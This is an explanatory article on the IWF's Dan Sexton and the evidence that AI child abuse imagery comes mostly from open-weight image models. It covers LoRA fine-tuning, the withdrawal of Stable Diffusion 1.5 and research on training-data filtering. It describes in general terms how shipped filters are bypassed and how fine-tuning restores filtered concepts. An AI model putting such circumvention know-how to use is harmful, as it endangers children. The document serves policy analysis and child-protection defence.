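# Dan Sexton on open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion derivatives and fine-tuning

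## Dan Sexton, the Internet Watch Foundation and image models that anyone can download

Dan Sexton joined the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds images of child sexual abuse online and presses their hosts to remove them, in February 2021. As its chief technology officer, he has spoken for the charity in the press and in Parliament about child sexual abuse material made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI CSAM). Since 2023 he has argued that this imagery comes mainly from image models that anyone can download, run at home and retrain, and that such models are much harder to police than a service running on a company's own computers. Judging that argument requires knowing what the IWF can and cannot see, and what happens to an image model once people can download it.

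### The IWF and what it can see

The internet industry set up the IWF in 1996 to run a hotline where the public could report criminal content, and to notify the companies hosting it. According to the IWF's *Who we are*, the charity has nearly 100 staff and is funded by private donations and by member companies, including internet providers, mobile operators and search engines. It has more than 200 members, and its *Generative AI Model Providers* invites AI developers to join. Its analysts work from public reports and also search for material themselves. In 2025 they confirmed 311,610 reports as containing or linking to CSAM, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

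This work would be a crime for almost anyone else. The IWF's *Our MOU, the law and assessing content* summarises *R v Bowden*, in which the court held that downloading an indecent image of a child counts as "making" one under the Protection of Children Act 1978. On that reading, police officers who copied a suspect's disk also committed the offence. Parliament responded with section 46 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which gives a defence to anyone who can prove that making the copy was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

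The IWF relies on that defence. The *Memorandum of Understanding* that the Crown Prosecution Service and the National Police Chiefs' Council signed in November 2022 sets out how prosecutors and police will apply it, and recognises the IWF as the notice-and-takedown body for England and Wales. This recognition is somewhat less than a licence, since people who handle the imagery must be acting within an identified duty, report promptly, store files securely and copy no more than they need. The IWF may keep images for up to two years, for purposes including training industry staff and building classifiers, which are programs that learn to recognise uncatalogued abuse imagery.

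The memorandum also warns that people who seek out this material without a legitimate duty can be prosecuted. Academics and journalists therefore cannot simply repeat an IWF count to check it, and much of the evidence on AI CSAM depends on reports from a few bodies with legal protection. The IWF also campaigns for changes in the law, which is a reason to treat its framing with some care. Its gradings are more reliable, since every analyst holds a grading certificate that the National Crime Agency runs.

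The charity mainly supplies its members with a list of hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from an image and that works as a digital fingerprint. A company can compare the hash of each upload with the list and block a match without anyone having to look at the picture again. The IWF list covers more than 2.8 million images. The method is limited because an image has no entry until an analyst has seen and assessed it. AI generators produce new images in quantity, and the IWF's first study of the subject, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), raised the question of whether they would "enfeeble" hash lists.

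According to the same study, the analysts may search the public parts of the web, including dark-web forums (sites reached only through anonymising software). They do not enter peer-to-peer networks or encrypted chats, and they see little behind paywalls. The police cover those areas and shared some intelligence for the study. No hotline can find images that never leave the computer they were made on. IWF figures therefore measure only what people post in places the IWF can search. They give a minimum for the amount of AI CSAM in existence and only an uncertain idea of the total.

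### Sexton's post

Sexton came to the IWF from the University of Cambridge, where he had run computing services for the engineering department. According to *Dan Sexton*, an undated IWF staff profile, he is in charge of information technology, cybersecurity and software development, and of the team that checks the quality of the charity's datasets. The best-known system under him is IntelliGrade. Analysts use it to grade the severity of an image and record details of the children in it, and the software generates the hash that goes to companies and police, according to Tech for Good's *New technology powers the fight against child abuse images*.

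This is an engineer's job, and Sexton learns about offenders' tools largely through it, from analysts' reports, the databases, and his dealings with technology companies and police forces on the charity's behalf. The analysts find evidence of the software offenders use as well as the images it produces. In March 2023, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, the IWF found that offenders were widely sharing a guide on dark-web forums to making AI CSAM with one particular mainstream image model.

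In *Our CTO*, his article in the IWF's annual report for 2023, Sexton says that watching new technologies for threats and opportunities is an important part of his job, and doubts that any technology could affect the charity's work as much as AI. Analysts had seen firsthand that year how offenders were misusing AI tools, and he called the speed of development "staggering". He also saw reasons for optimism. The Online Safety Act had just become law, and he hoped it would lead to the use of hash-matching wherever there was a high risk of people distributing CSAM. Government and industry were also discussing "safety by design", which means building protections into a product before its release.

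Those two hopes concern different moments. Hash-matching catches an image when somebody tries to upload or share it. Safety by design, as Sexton presents it, is supposed to stop the image from being made. When a model runs on a private computer, only safety by design can affect that step. Sexton made that case in interviews and in evidence to MPs, but not in the article, which never mentions downloadable models.

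It is unclear whether Sexton is still the IWF's chief technology officer. The IWF's *AI giving offenders 'DIY child sexual abuse' tool* (2025) records that he held the post when he gave evidence to the parliamentary committee on the Crime and Policing Bill on 27 March 2025. An undated list of the charity's leadership, *Our Executive Team*, gives him the same title. In November 2026 the charity began recruiting for "a new executive role", which will combine technology with product and report to the chief executive, according to its advertisement, *Chief Technology & Product Officer*. The advertisement does not mention Sexton, and the charity could have created the post either because he was leaving or because it wanted to reorganise around him.

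### Where the safeguards sit

An image model turns a written description into a picture. During training, a computer uses a very large number of captioned images to gradually adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its output fits the captions well. The weights hold everything the model has learned and can be saved as an ordinary file. Anyone who has that file and software to run it can use the model.

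A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so every request and every picture passes through the company's systems. The company can refuse certain requests, check each picture before sending it, keep records and shut the accounts of people who break the rules. If a filter is weak, the developer can repair it for all users at once. These safeguards depend on the company wanting them and keeping them working. An Associated Press story that The Independent carried in October 2023 reported that producers of abuse material did not favour most of the image generators of 2022, because those products had mechanisms to block it.

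The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, and people download it and run it on their own machines. The company receives none of their requests and has no accounts to close. The developer may ship a filter with the weights, but the filter also runs on the user's computer, under the user's control. The IWF said in 2023 that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline "with no opportunity for detection".

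This leaves the developer of an open-weight model with the decisions it makes before release: which images to leave out of the training data, what to test for, and whether to publish at all. That year the IWF said that closed models must have protections built in, and that models in general should have regulatory oversight before they went on the market or became open source. The timing matters a great deal for open models, because after release there are copies on many private machines.

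Most people who download an image model do nothing wrong with it. With open weights, researchers can examine a model directly, artists can adapt it to their own work, and nobody has to send private material to a company. The risk comes from the same openness, which is why the dispute over open weights has been hard to settle.

The dispute centres on the model Stable Diffusion, which the London company Stability AI released to the public in August 2022 after working with academic researchers in Munich and the American company Runway. Users could download it as a file, whereas its best-known rivals at the time, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, ran only on their makers' servers. Several versions followed, including the lightly filtered Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is the main "older version" that critics have in mind.

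Sexton, the IWF and most newspapers call such models "open source". Strictly, that term means software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. "Open weight" means only that people can download the weights and run and alter the model, whatever the licence says and whether or not the developer has published the training data. The first Stable Diffusion licence banned a list of uses, including the exploitation of minors, so the model was never open source in the strict sense. The ban gave the developer grounds for legal action against people who broke it, but they could still run the model. The looser usage matters little for Sexton's purposes, because the risk he describes arises once people have the weights.

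### Fine-tuning and small add-on files

Fine-tuning means training a general-purpose model, called the base model, on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it becomes better at one style or subject. A studio might do this to get pictures that match its own drawings. Training an image model from scratch takes a great deal of computing power, but fine-tuning takes far less because the base model can already make pictures and only needs adjusting.

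A developer can make misuse harder by leaving whole categories of image out of the training data, so that the base model is bad at producing them. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further on images they choose, including the kinds the developer left out. How much difference the developer's selection makes in practice varies with the model.

Ordinary fine-tuning rewrites a model's weights and produces a second model as large as the first. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights, which are stored in large tables of numbers, unchanged. It learns corrections to these tables and stores each one as two much narrower tables, which the computer multiplies together when the model runs. ("Low rank" is the mathematical term for a table that can be built up in this way.) The user saves only the narrow tables, in a small add-on file that does nothing by itself but changes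 the base model's behaviour when someone loads the two together.

The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes LoRA as a way to customise models "with minimal technical skill or financial resources". Most LoRA users are hobbyists and artists, but anyone trying to control misuse has to deal with two files. The base model is a lawful general-purpose product that very many people already have. The add-on carries the specialised ability, and people can share it about as easily as a batch of photographs, without the base model's developer knowing it exists. Removing it from one website leaves every other copy working. In 2023, the IWF had already asked search engines to stop listing links to fine-tuned models with a known connection to AI CSAM.

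### What UK law covered in 2023

The images were illegal under existing law. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended in 1994, covers "pseudo-photographs" of children, meaning images that look like photographs, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". A pseudo-photograph does not have to show a real child or derive from one. Pictures that do not look like photographs, such as cartoons and drawings, fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child.

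Analysts applied both laws to AI material that year without apparent difficulty. For the IWF's 2023 study, twelve of them assessed 11,108 AI-generated images that had been selected from a single dark-web forum as the most likely to be criminal. They judged 2,562 to be criminal pseudo-photographs and another 416 to be criminal prohibited images. Police took the same approach, promising in a statement in the IWF's *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI* to investigate people who make, share or view a pseudo-image just as if the child were real.

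Downloading a general-purpose image model was lawful, and still is. Written guides to making AI CSAM were also lawful, through an accident of drafting. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 had made it a crime to possess a "paedophile manual", but its definition left out pseudo-photographs, which are most of what an AI model produces.

The IWF said only that the legal status of models altered for the purpose was "a more complicated question". *R v Fellows and Arnold*, an older case that the IWF also summarises, suggests why. The Court of Appeal held that a computer file counts as a copy of a photograph if its data represent that photograph in another form. A file of weights does not easily fit that description, because it represents no particular picture, though it can produce any number of them. The government said in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet of May 2026 that such models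 were "not currently illegal". The Act contains a new offence to change that, covering what it calls CSA image-generators.

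## Which image models offenders use: Sexton's 2023 warnings and the evidence since

Sexton developed his argument about downloadable models between July and October 2023. At first he worried mostly about the time of analysts and police officers, who try to identify the children in abuse images so that someone can protect them. In *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI as IWF ‘sounds alarm’* (2023), the Internet Watch Foundation's July press release on its first confirmed AI CSAM, he warned that analysts could "waste precious time" trying to help "children that do not exist" while real victims "fall between the cracks". Chris Farrimond of the National Crime Agency shared this concern, although he said that AI material had featured in only "a handful of cases" so far.

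Sexton also said that offenders were getting round the safety measures on AI image generators, but he did not say which generators. The remark could apply to a filter that a company runs on its own servers or to one that comes with a downloaded model, and nothing else he said that month singled out open-weight models.

He did single them out in September, in an interview with the Guardian; SACPA's *Paedophiles using open source AI to create child sexual abuse content* (2023) is a repost of the article. The content the IWF had seen, Sexton said, "we believe is actually being generated using open source software", which people had downloaded, run on their own computers and modified. He called this "a much harder problem to fix". (A similar line in the same article, that once an open model is out "you can't put it back in the jar", belongs to Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce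 and was speaking to a House of Lords committee.)

When Sexton said "we believe", the charity had published a count of only seven webpages and had no reliable way to trace a picture to the program that made it. His belief seems to have come largely from what offenders wrote to each other. He said members of "a technical community" on dark-web forums had discussed Stable Diffusion, compared models, and shared images, model files and guides. Stability AI had already told the BBC that it prohibited any illegal use of its products.

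In October Sexton told the Associated Press that companies with closed models appeared to have been more successful at blocking misuse, whereas "You can't regulate what people are doing on their computers". In the same story, David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, said that older versions of Stable Diffusion were "overwhelmingly the software of choice" for people making this material. Sexton does not seem to have said anything publicly about the older versions in particular. Thiel's claim is stronger than Sexton's and harder to support, since it implies that nearly everyone making this material uses one family of models.

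The way downloadable models work makes them harder to police than a hosted service. Whether most AI CSAM comes from them is a separate factual question, and the IWF's own figures are the obvious place to look for an answer.

### What the IWF has counted

The charity began recording AI material separately in May 2023. Between 24 May and 30 June, its analysts investigated 29 reports of webpages suspected of containing AI CSAM and confirmed seven. Each report concerns one web address, which can hold many images, including both photographs of abuse and AI images.

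The forum study that autumn used a different method. The IWF started with all 20,254 AI-generated images that users had posted to the forum in a single month and set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly not criminal. Its analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours on the remaining 11,108, about 28 seconds per image, and judged 2,978 criminal. That was about 27% of the images they assessed and 15% of all the AI images posted to the forum that month. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF Briefing* (2023), written for MPs, lists 564 of the 2,562 criminal pseudo-photographs as Category A, the most serious of the three grades in UK sentencing.

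The apparent scale of the problem depends heavily on where analysts look, and the hotline's routine work suggested a much smaller one. In 2023 the IWF acted on 51 reports of AI material, 42 of realistic imagery and nine of non-photographic imagery. These reports covered a few dozen webpages and exclude the forum study, which found nearly 3,000 criminal images in one month on one forum.

That affects how to read the later figures. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025, and 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 together. The 2024 figure for still images in the table below comes from subtraction.

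| Period | Reports with realistic AI CSAM | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | – | – |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | – | 6,310 | – |

The Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) publicity for 2025 concentrated on AI videos, which rose from 13 to 3,443. The combined total of AI images and videos rose by only 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. AI stills made up only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded that year, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

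The number of still images then rose again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reported 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. That comparison uses a 2025 figure of 4,512, slightly below the one in the IWF's annual report. The increase is real on the IWF's measure, but 2025 was a low base. The 2026 figure is about 80% above the average half-year of 2024 and 175% above the average half-year of 2025. The article also reproduces an IWF post of 30 September 2026 that calls Sexton "our CTO", so he still held the job a few weeks before the charity advertised its new technology and product role.

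These numbers depend on where analysts search and what the public reports, as well as on how much AI CSAM exists. In one batch of AI reports, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* attributed 78% to members of the public, who had come across the material on open websites. Analysts also label an item as AI-made only when its source or metadata indicates this. As the pictures become more realistic, more of them are probably counted as ordinary photographs, which would make the AI figures too low by a growing margin.

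### Why the counts give no share for each model

None of these figures directly measures how often offenders use open or closed models. The IWF publishes the severity of AI images and the apparent age and sex of the children in them, but no breakdown by the model that made them. It is usually hard to tell from a finished image which model produced it. Some files include a record of the software used, but many do not, so a count based on those records would overrepresent the programs that leave them. Offenders can also use several tools on one image, in which case it has no single source.

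The rise in videos is the closest thing to a test of Sexton's warnings. Developers released several open-weight video models in 2025, and IWF analysts say that offenders adopted them immediately and may have moved from making still images to making videos. The increase fits that account well, but the IWF adds that it does not record such a shift, and that the new models "may also have contributed" to the increase alongside changes in searching and reporting.

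Commercial video generators were improving over the same period, so the timing alone does not show which kind of model was responsible. But *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation's main report on AI CSAM that year, cites an estimate that open models trail hosted commercial ones by several months. If offenders could easily have used the best hosted generators, one might expect the jump in videos to have come before good open models were available. Together, the lag and the timing are some evidence for Sexton's view, though the evidence would be stronger if anyone had measured how offenders' tools changed during the year.

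Most of the remaining evidence comes from forums. The Internet Watch Foundation concluded in March 2026 that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM". The wording is close to Thiel's in 2023, but covers open models in general. The charity points to the lack of any meaningful moderation on a user's own machine.

Its analysts have also seen offenders warn each other against using hosted models, including Grok Imagine, the image tool of Elon Musk's company xAI. Some forums ban members who try to make CSAM with these models. The users fear that the company will keep records of their activity and that the police will trace them.

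This is better evidence than Sexton offered in September 2023, when he reported that offenders were discussing open models. The newer observations include offenders' reasons for avoiding closed models, and these are the reasons his argument would predict. Forum members also swap models and add-on files. Nobody outside the developer can do this with a closed model unless its weights leak, so analysts who see members swapping these files know that some of them are using open weights.

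It is much less clear how far this extends beyond the forums. People who join an anonymous forum to discuss software are likely to be more cautious and technically skilled than other offenders, which makes them more likely to run a model at home. Someone who uses a simple app once has little reason to join. The IWF limits its remark about the fear of hosted services to "these specific dark web offender communities". Sexton's claim looks right for the forums, and probably for much of the material that circulates from them, but there is no good estimate for everyone else who makes AI CSAM.

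### Grok and the single-purpose apps

The best-known evidence about hosted services comes from January 2026, when users of the social network X were making sexualised images of real people with its AI assistant, Grok. Grok runs on its owner's servers, so it counts as a closed model here. Hansard's *Social Media* (2026) records that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs in a Commons debate on 12 January that the IWF had reported "criminal imagery" of children.

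The IWF's own evidence was limited to 16 images that an offender had posted on a dark-web forum and attributed to Grok Imagine. Analysts judged three of them criminal, all in Category C, the least serious grade, and another eight exploitative but lawful. The IWF could not verify that Grok had produced any of the images. It also found that most users of such forums did not want to use Grok, because they thought a large public platform would get them caught.

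Three unverified images are very few compared with thousands from other sources. But this count covers images found on a forum, and the people most likely to use Grok were on X. The IWF cites a Guardian report of a study that estimated Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. That total is not a count of CSAM and should not be compared with the IWF's figures, but it indicates how much a hosted model can produce when safeguards are weak and a very large number of people already have access.

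In the same debate, the shadow technology secretary said that the IWF had found cases of offenders using Grok together with other AI tools to make Category A material. If so, a hosted model was one step in the process, and the material may not be clearly classifiable as the product of an open or a closed model.

The Grok case shows that closed models are safe only if the companies running them make them so. Sexton said in 2023 that closed providers had appeared to do better at blocking misuse and that home computers were the harder problem, and the Grok case does not refute this. X responded by restricting image-making to paying subscribers, which Kendall called inadequate. Ofcom, the UK regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation into X. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block the site. These measures illustrate Sexton's point about control,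 since none of them would affect a model file on a private computer.

Single-purpose apps more seriously challenge the claim that open models run at home are the main source. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Other services combine a chatbot with an image generator, and the IWF received its first reports of AI CSAM on chatbot services in June 2025. Some members of the public had reached these companion sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. The IWF also found subscription platforms offering ready-made models of children. All of these services require far less skill than forum users needed in 2023.

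Nudify apps also bring in different people, including children. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls came forward as victims of such apps, and 11 boys had taken part in making or spreading the images. In a survey by the UK Safer Internet Centre, 12% of those aged 13 to 17 said they had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. A study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The study's definitions differ from the IWF's, and it does not identify the software used. But its estimate is so far above the IWF's 8,029 that most of this activity must be taking place where the hotline does not see it, and quite possibly more people make such images with apps than with models they run at home.

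That would not mean closed models were responsible. As the Internet Watch Foundation points out, "cloud-based" describes where a model runs, and an open-weight model can run on a company's servers as well as on a laptop. The seller of a nudify app could download an open-weight model, adapt it and charge for access without the original developer knowing. The number of sellers who do this is not publicly known. In such a case, the developer's decision to release the weights would still have mattered, as Sexton argued. But the police would be dealing with a business with servers, advertisements and payment records, which is an easier target than a computer in someone's home.

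## Whether a released model can be withdrawn: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the dispute over open weights, 2023 to 2026

A developer who regrets publishing a model can take the file down. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a good test of what that achieves, because its developer took it down almost two years after releasing it and more than a year after the first public warnings that people were using Stable Diffusion to make AI CSAM.

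### The release and removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022. Stability AI had paid for the computing power used to create the training dataset and the model, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an article by AI safety specialists. A Stability AI spokesperson told them that the company had not released or maintained 1.5, and that its later versions had "robust safeguards", including filtered training data. Stability AI has nevertheless taken credit for how widely the whole Stable Diffusion family is used. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September records Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, telling peers that by some estimates Stable Diffusion, "our flagship image model", made about 80% of the world's AI-generated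 images. Version 1.5 probably accounted for a good part of that.

Much of the concern about 1.5 stems from its training data. The model learned from parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion entries compiled by the non-profit LAION. Each entry pairs a caption with a link to a picture elsewhere on the web, so the dataset contains no pictures, as LAION pointed out. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of instances of known CSAM among the linked images. He compared their hashes with those of catalogued abuse images, then searched for pictures resembling the matches and ran classifiers to find further candidates, which outside organisations verified. The researchers did not view the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained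 on Child Abuse*. The sources of the pictures included mainstream social media and popular adult video sites.

Those images made up less than one in a million of the dataset's entries, so their effect on the model is easy to overstate. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), the American child-safety non-profit Thorn called 1.5 "a uniquely high risk", partly because its training data contained CSAM and partly because it combined explicit images of adults with ordinary pictures of children. The combination probably matters more for what the model can do, since image models can combine things they have learned separately. Removing every known abuse image would matter a great deal to the people in the pictures, but it would leave that ability in place.

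On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset made with the IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group. LAION had deleted more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Many of the links were probably dead already, and The Decoder reports that LAION regards the number as an upper limit. Anyone with an old copy of the dataset can delete the same entries. Deleting them helps whoever trains the next model but doesn't change Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights already reflect the old data and contain no entries to delete.

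Runway removed 1.5 from Hugging Face, a popular hosting site for AI models, that same month. The IEEE Spectrum article suggests that the removal was prompted by questions sent to Hugging Face for the article about why it still hosted the model. Hugging Face replied that it had not taken the model down and referred the questions to Runway, which did not respond. Runway told the Associated Press that it was retiring research models it no longer maintained. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute had counted more than six million downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month. Software often fetches the same file repeatedly, so this is not a count of people, but it does mean a great many copies were made. When the article appeared, another large site was still offering the model along with hundreds of derivatives.

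### What withdrawal can and cannot do

The argument that release is irreversible starts with the copies people have already downloaded. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer and the hosting sites can stop further downloads but cannot revoke those copies. People who have them can also pass them on.

The surviving copies would matter less if their safeguards worked, but Kapoor and colleagues report that users easily bypassed the filter Stability AI shipped with Stable Diffusion. The developer cannot force a fix onto copies already downloaded.

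The remaining option is to release a replacement, but unlike a typical software update that fixes a flaw, a new model does not overwrite the old one. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said of language models that "the previous model does not evaporate" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 8 November 2023). Stable Diffusion 1.5 still worked after Stability AI released more heavily filtered versions, and people who wanted explicit images had a reason to keep it. Thiel's report predicted that the effects of the model's training would be "with us for some time to come", according to a Forbes article in the AI Incident Database.

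Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection put the conclusion bluntly in a December 2023 Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), saying, "We can't take that back." Ian Hogarth made the same point about open models in general in his remark to the Lords about the jar.

Sexton called open models harder to fix and said that nobody could regulate what people do on their own computers. These claims imply that a recall would fail, but he does not seem to have said so. He was also talking largely about models that offenders had altered. "It's been taught what child sexual abuse material is," he told the Guardian, in the article that SACPA reposted. Withdrawing the base model would leave those altered versions working.

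Sexton does not appear to have called for a ban on releasing open-weight models either. In 2023 the IWF asked for regulatory oversight before release, which is a weaker demand than a ban. In July 2024 it admitted Stability AI as a member, and the IWF's chief executive said she was "delighted", according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Stability AI joins IWF’s mission to make internet a safer space* (2024). Her welcome suggests that the charity did not want to end open release altogether.

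Withdrawal still has some effect, though it will hardly hinder a determined offender. A file removed from the big hosting sites takes more effort to find, and a company choosing a base model for a new app is less likely to pick one that its developer has abandoned. Thiel recommended withdrawing models built on 1.5 unless they had proper safeguards, and Thorn also sees a role for hosting sites in removing risky models, according to Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*. Kapoor and colleagues, writing about sexual images of adults made without consent, thought it generally unfeasible to stop the spread of base models but "feasible and warranted" to crack down on versions tailored to make such images. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI CSAM, because tailored versions have fewer copies in circulation and no innocent users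 who would lose access.

### The open-weights debate in the Lords

Brooks, whose company published open models, appeared with Hogarth before the Lords committee in September 2023. He conceded that a model cannot be withdrawn once "the genie is out of the bottle", but he and Hogarth disagreed about how much this should count against openness.

Hogarth criticized several things about closed models. Their developers keep the training data secret, the market tends to concentrate in a few companies, and a government that uses them may have to hand over sensitive data. But he thought a closed system gave governments something closer to an off switch, whereas open release made it harder to deploy a technology cautiously. He cited the fine-tuning of open image models to make CSAM as an example of harm already happening. He did not propose a ban either, and asked for a "thoughtful and nuanced way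 forward".

Brooks replied that a model could be both open and safe, and that hospitals and small firms could benefit from open models. To counter deliberate misuse, he proposed several layers of protection: developers could work on the model before release, companies running applications could filter requests and outputs, and online platforms could detect harmful content before it spread.

This scheme is reasonable for most products, but when someone runs a model at home, the case that concerns Sexton, only the first layer can stop an image from being made. Brooks also warned that responsibility could become diffuse when one company trains a model and others adapt and distribute it. Something similar happened with 1.5, when Stability AI said it had not released the model and Hugging Face referred questions to Runway.

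Later in the same inquiry, which was about language models, Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai argued that openness lets many people test a technology and fix its faults. "Security through secrecy and obscurity is not the way forward," he said, and he warned that very expensive testing requirements would leave the field to a few rich companies. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face added that researchers need access to models to improve them. Another witness, Adriano Koshiyama of the auditing company Holistic AI, gave a counterexample. Academics had documented racial and gender bias in open facial recognition models, but nobody had fixed the models and people kept using them.

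Stowell asked how anyone could test a model before release if private users were going to fine-tune it afterwards. Solaiman answered that Hugging Face could take weights down from its platform and that developers published their test results in documents called model cards. These measures are useful, but they don't affect copies that people have already altered at home. Solaiman also said researchers had far fewer tests for image models than for language models.

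Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argued more broadly for open AI in the Guardian article that carried Sexton's warning. He said it kept the technology from being "controlled by a handful of very large corporates". He accepted that some people would misuse it, but suggested that others could adapt open software to help solve the problem.

The history of LAION-5B gives defenders of openness some support. Thiel could search the dataset because it was public, and outsiders have no comparable way to check the data behind a closed model. But finding the fault did not repair the models people had already downloaded, and Koshiyama had seen much the same thing with facial recognition.

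### Marginal risk

Open models can be misused and still add little to an existing danger. Kapoor and colleagues therefore assess marginal risk, the harm that open release adds to what closed models and older technologies already make possible. In their six-step framework, an analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

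Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects including biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Only one, the study of AI CSAM that Stanford and Thorn researchers published in June 2023, covered every step. It found that most computer-generated CSAM came from Stable Diffusion models and that their open weights made monitoring hard. Kapoor's group includes people from Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, who had little reason to exaggerate the dangers of openness. In its own analysis of intimate images of adults, the group also concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk".

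Before AI generators, synthetic CSAM was mostly unrealistic, for example in the style of anime, and a convincing fake took skill and time, according to *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. In Thorn's case study, 82.8% of sampled AI images looked photorealistic, up from 66% in its earlier analysis.

The comparison with closed models is less well supported. NTIA says that open models generate most AI CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery, but it gives no count, and the IWF's evidence has the same gap. NTIA also acknowledges that a closed model produced the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. It still concludes that open models raise the risk of CSAM above that posed by closed models and existing technologies, because they allow so much material to be made so quickly.

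NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) advised the government to monitor open weights but not to mandate limits on them for the time being. The report covered models with at least 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, and NTIA knew of no open image model above the threshold. The agency therefore documented a serious harm from models too small to fall within the report's scope. It also left open how to weigh the spread of abuse imagery against the benefits of openness.

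AI CSAM differs from most of the harms in the open-weights debate because people have already produced it, using models that were small and are now old. A rule that applies only above a certain size would not have covered those models. Forecasts about biological weapons or cyberattacks usually concern what the next large model might do, and there it makes sense to ask for better evidence before restricting anything.

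Their age also makes the case for restricting new releases harder to judge. If 1.5 is already on a great many computers, another open model of similar ability may add very little risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open models generally, and notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with what is already available. But the comparison can mislead if developers repeat it at every release, since many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Open video models also gave offenders an ability that 1.5 could not, so they probably added much more risk than another still-image generator would have.

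### Whether filtering the training data helps

Developers can still choose what goes into the next model. In April 2024 Stability AI and nine other companies committed to principles organised by Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to remove CSAM from training data, keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content, assess models before hosting them and report on progress every year from 2025. Joining the IWF gave the company access to the hash list, which can help it find known abuse images. The list does not help separate depictions of children from adult content, because it does not include ordinary photographs of children.

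Experiments since then suggest that filtering protects an open model much less than a closed one. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tried removing all images of children from the training data. They tested more than 20 automated detection methods, and the best found 94% of the children, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of the usual size. They then trained models on filtered data and, because making CSAM would be illegal, tested whether the models could produce a harmless combination instead, a child wearing glasses.

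They treat a model as secure against a given misuser if success would take unreasonably long:

*t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q* ≥ *t*max

Here *t*₁ is the time needed to alter the model, *t*₂ the time to make and check one picture, *Q* the number of attempts needed for a likely success, and *t*max a period the developer chooses, such as 20 years. Users of a closed model usually cannot alter it, so its developer can concentrate on making *Q* very large. An open model would have to be about as hard to alter as a new one is to train from scratch, and current models fall far short of that. In the experiments, filtering made misuse somewhat harder for people who left the model unchanged, but fine-tuning could restore the missing concept even after perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering offers "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models".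 Filtering also made the models worse at innocent subjects, such as playgrounds and mothers.

A child with glasses is only a stand-in, and filtering out sexual content instead of children might work differently. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same image model repeatedly, varying the dataset's size and its share of unsafe images (from 0 to 9.6%). The share determined how much unsafe output the model produced, and filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. But the rate of unsafe output was still 13.6% after they removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged. Further training on entirely safe pictures raised the rate by 8.7 percentage points, so a user could weaken the protection without meaning to. "Unsafe" is a much broader category than CSAM, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a model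 would produce abuse imagery.

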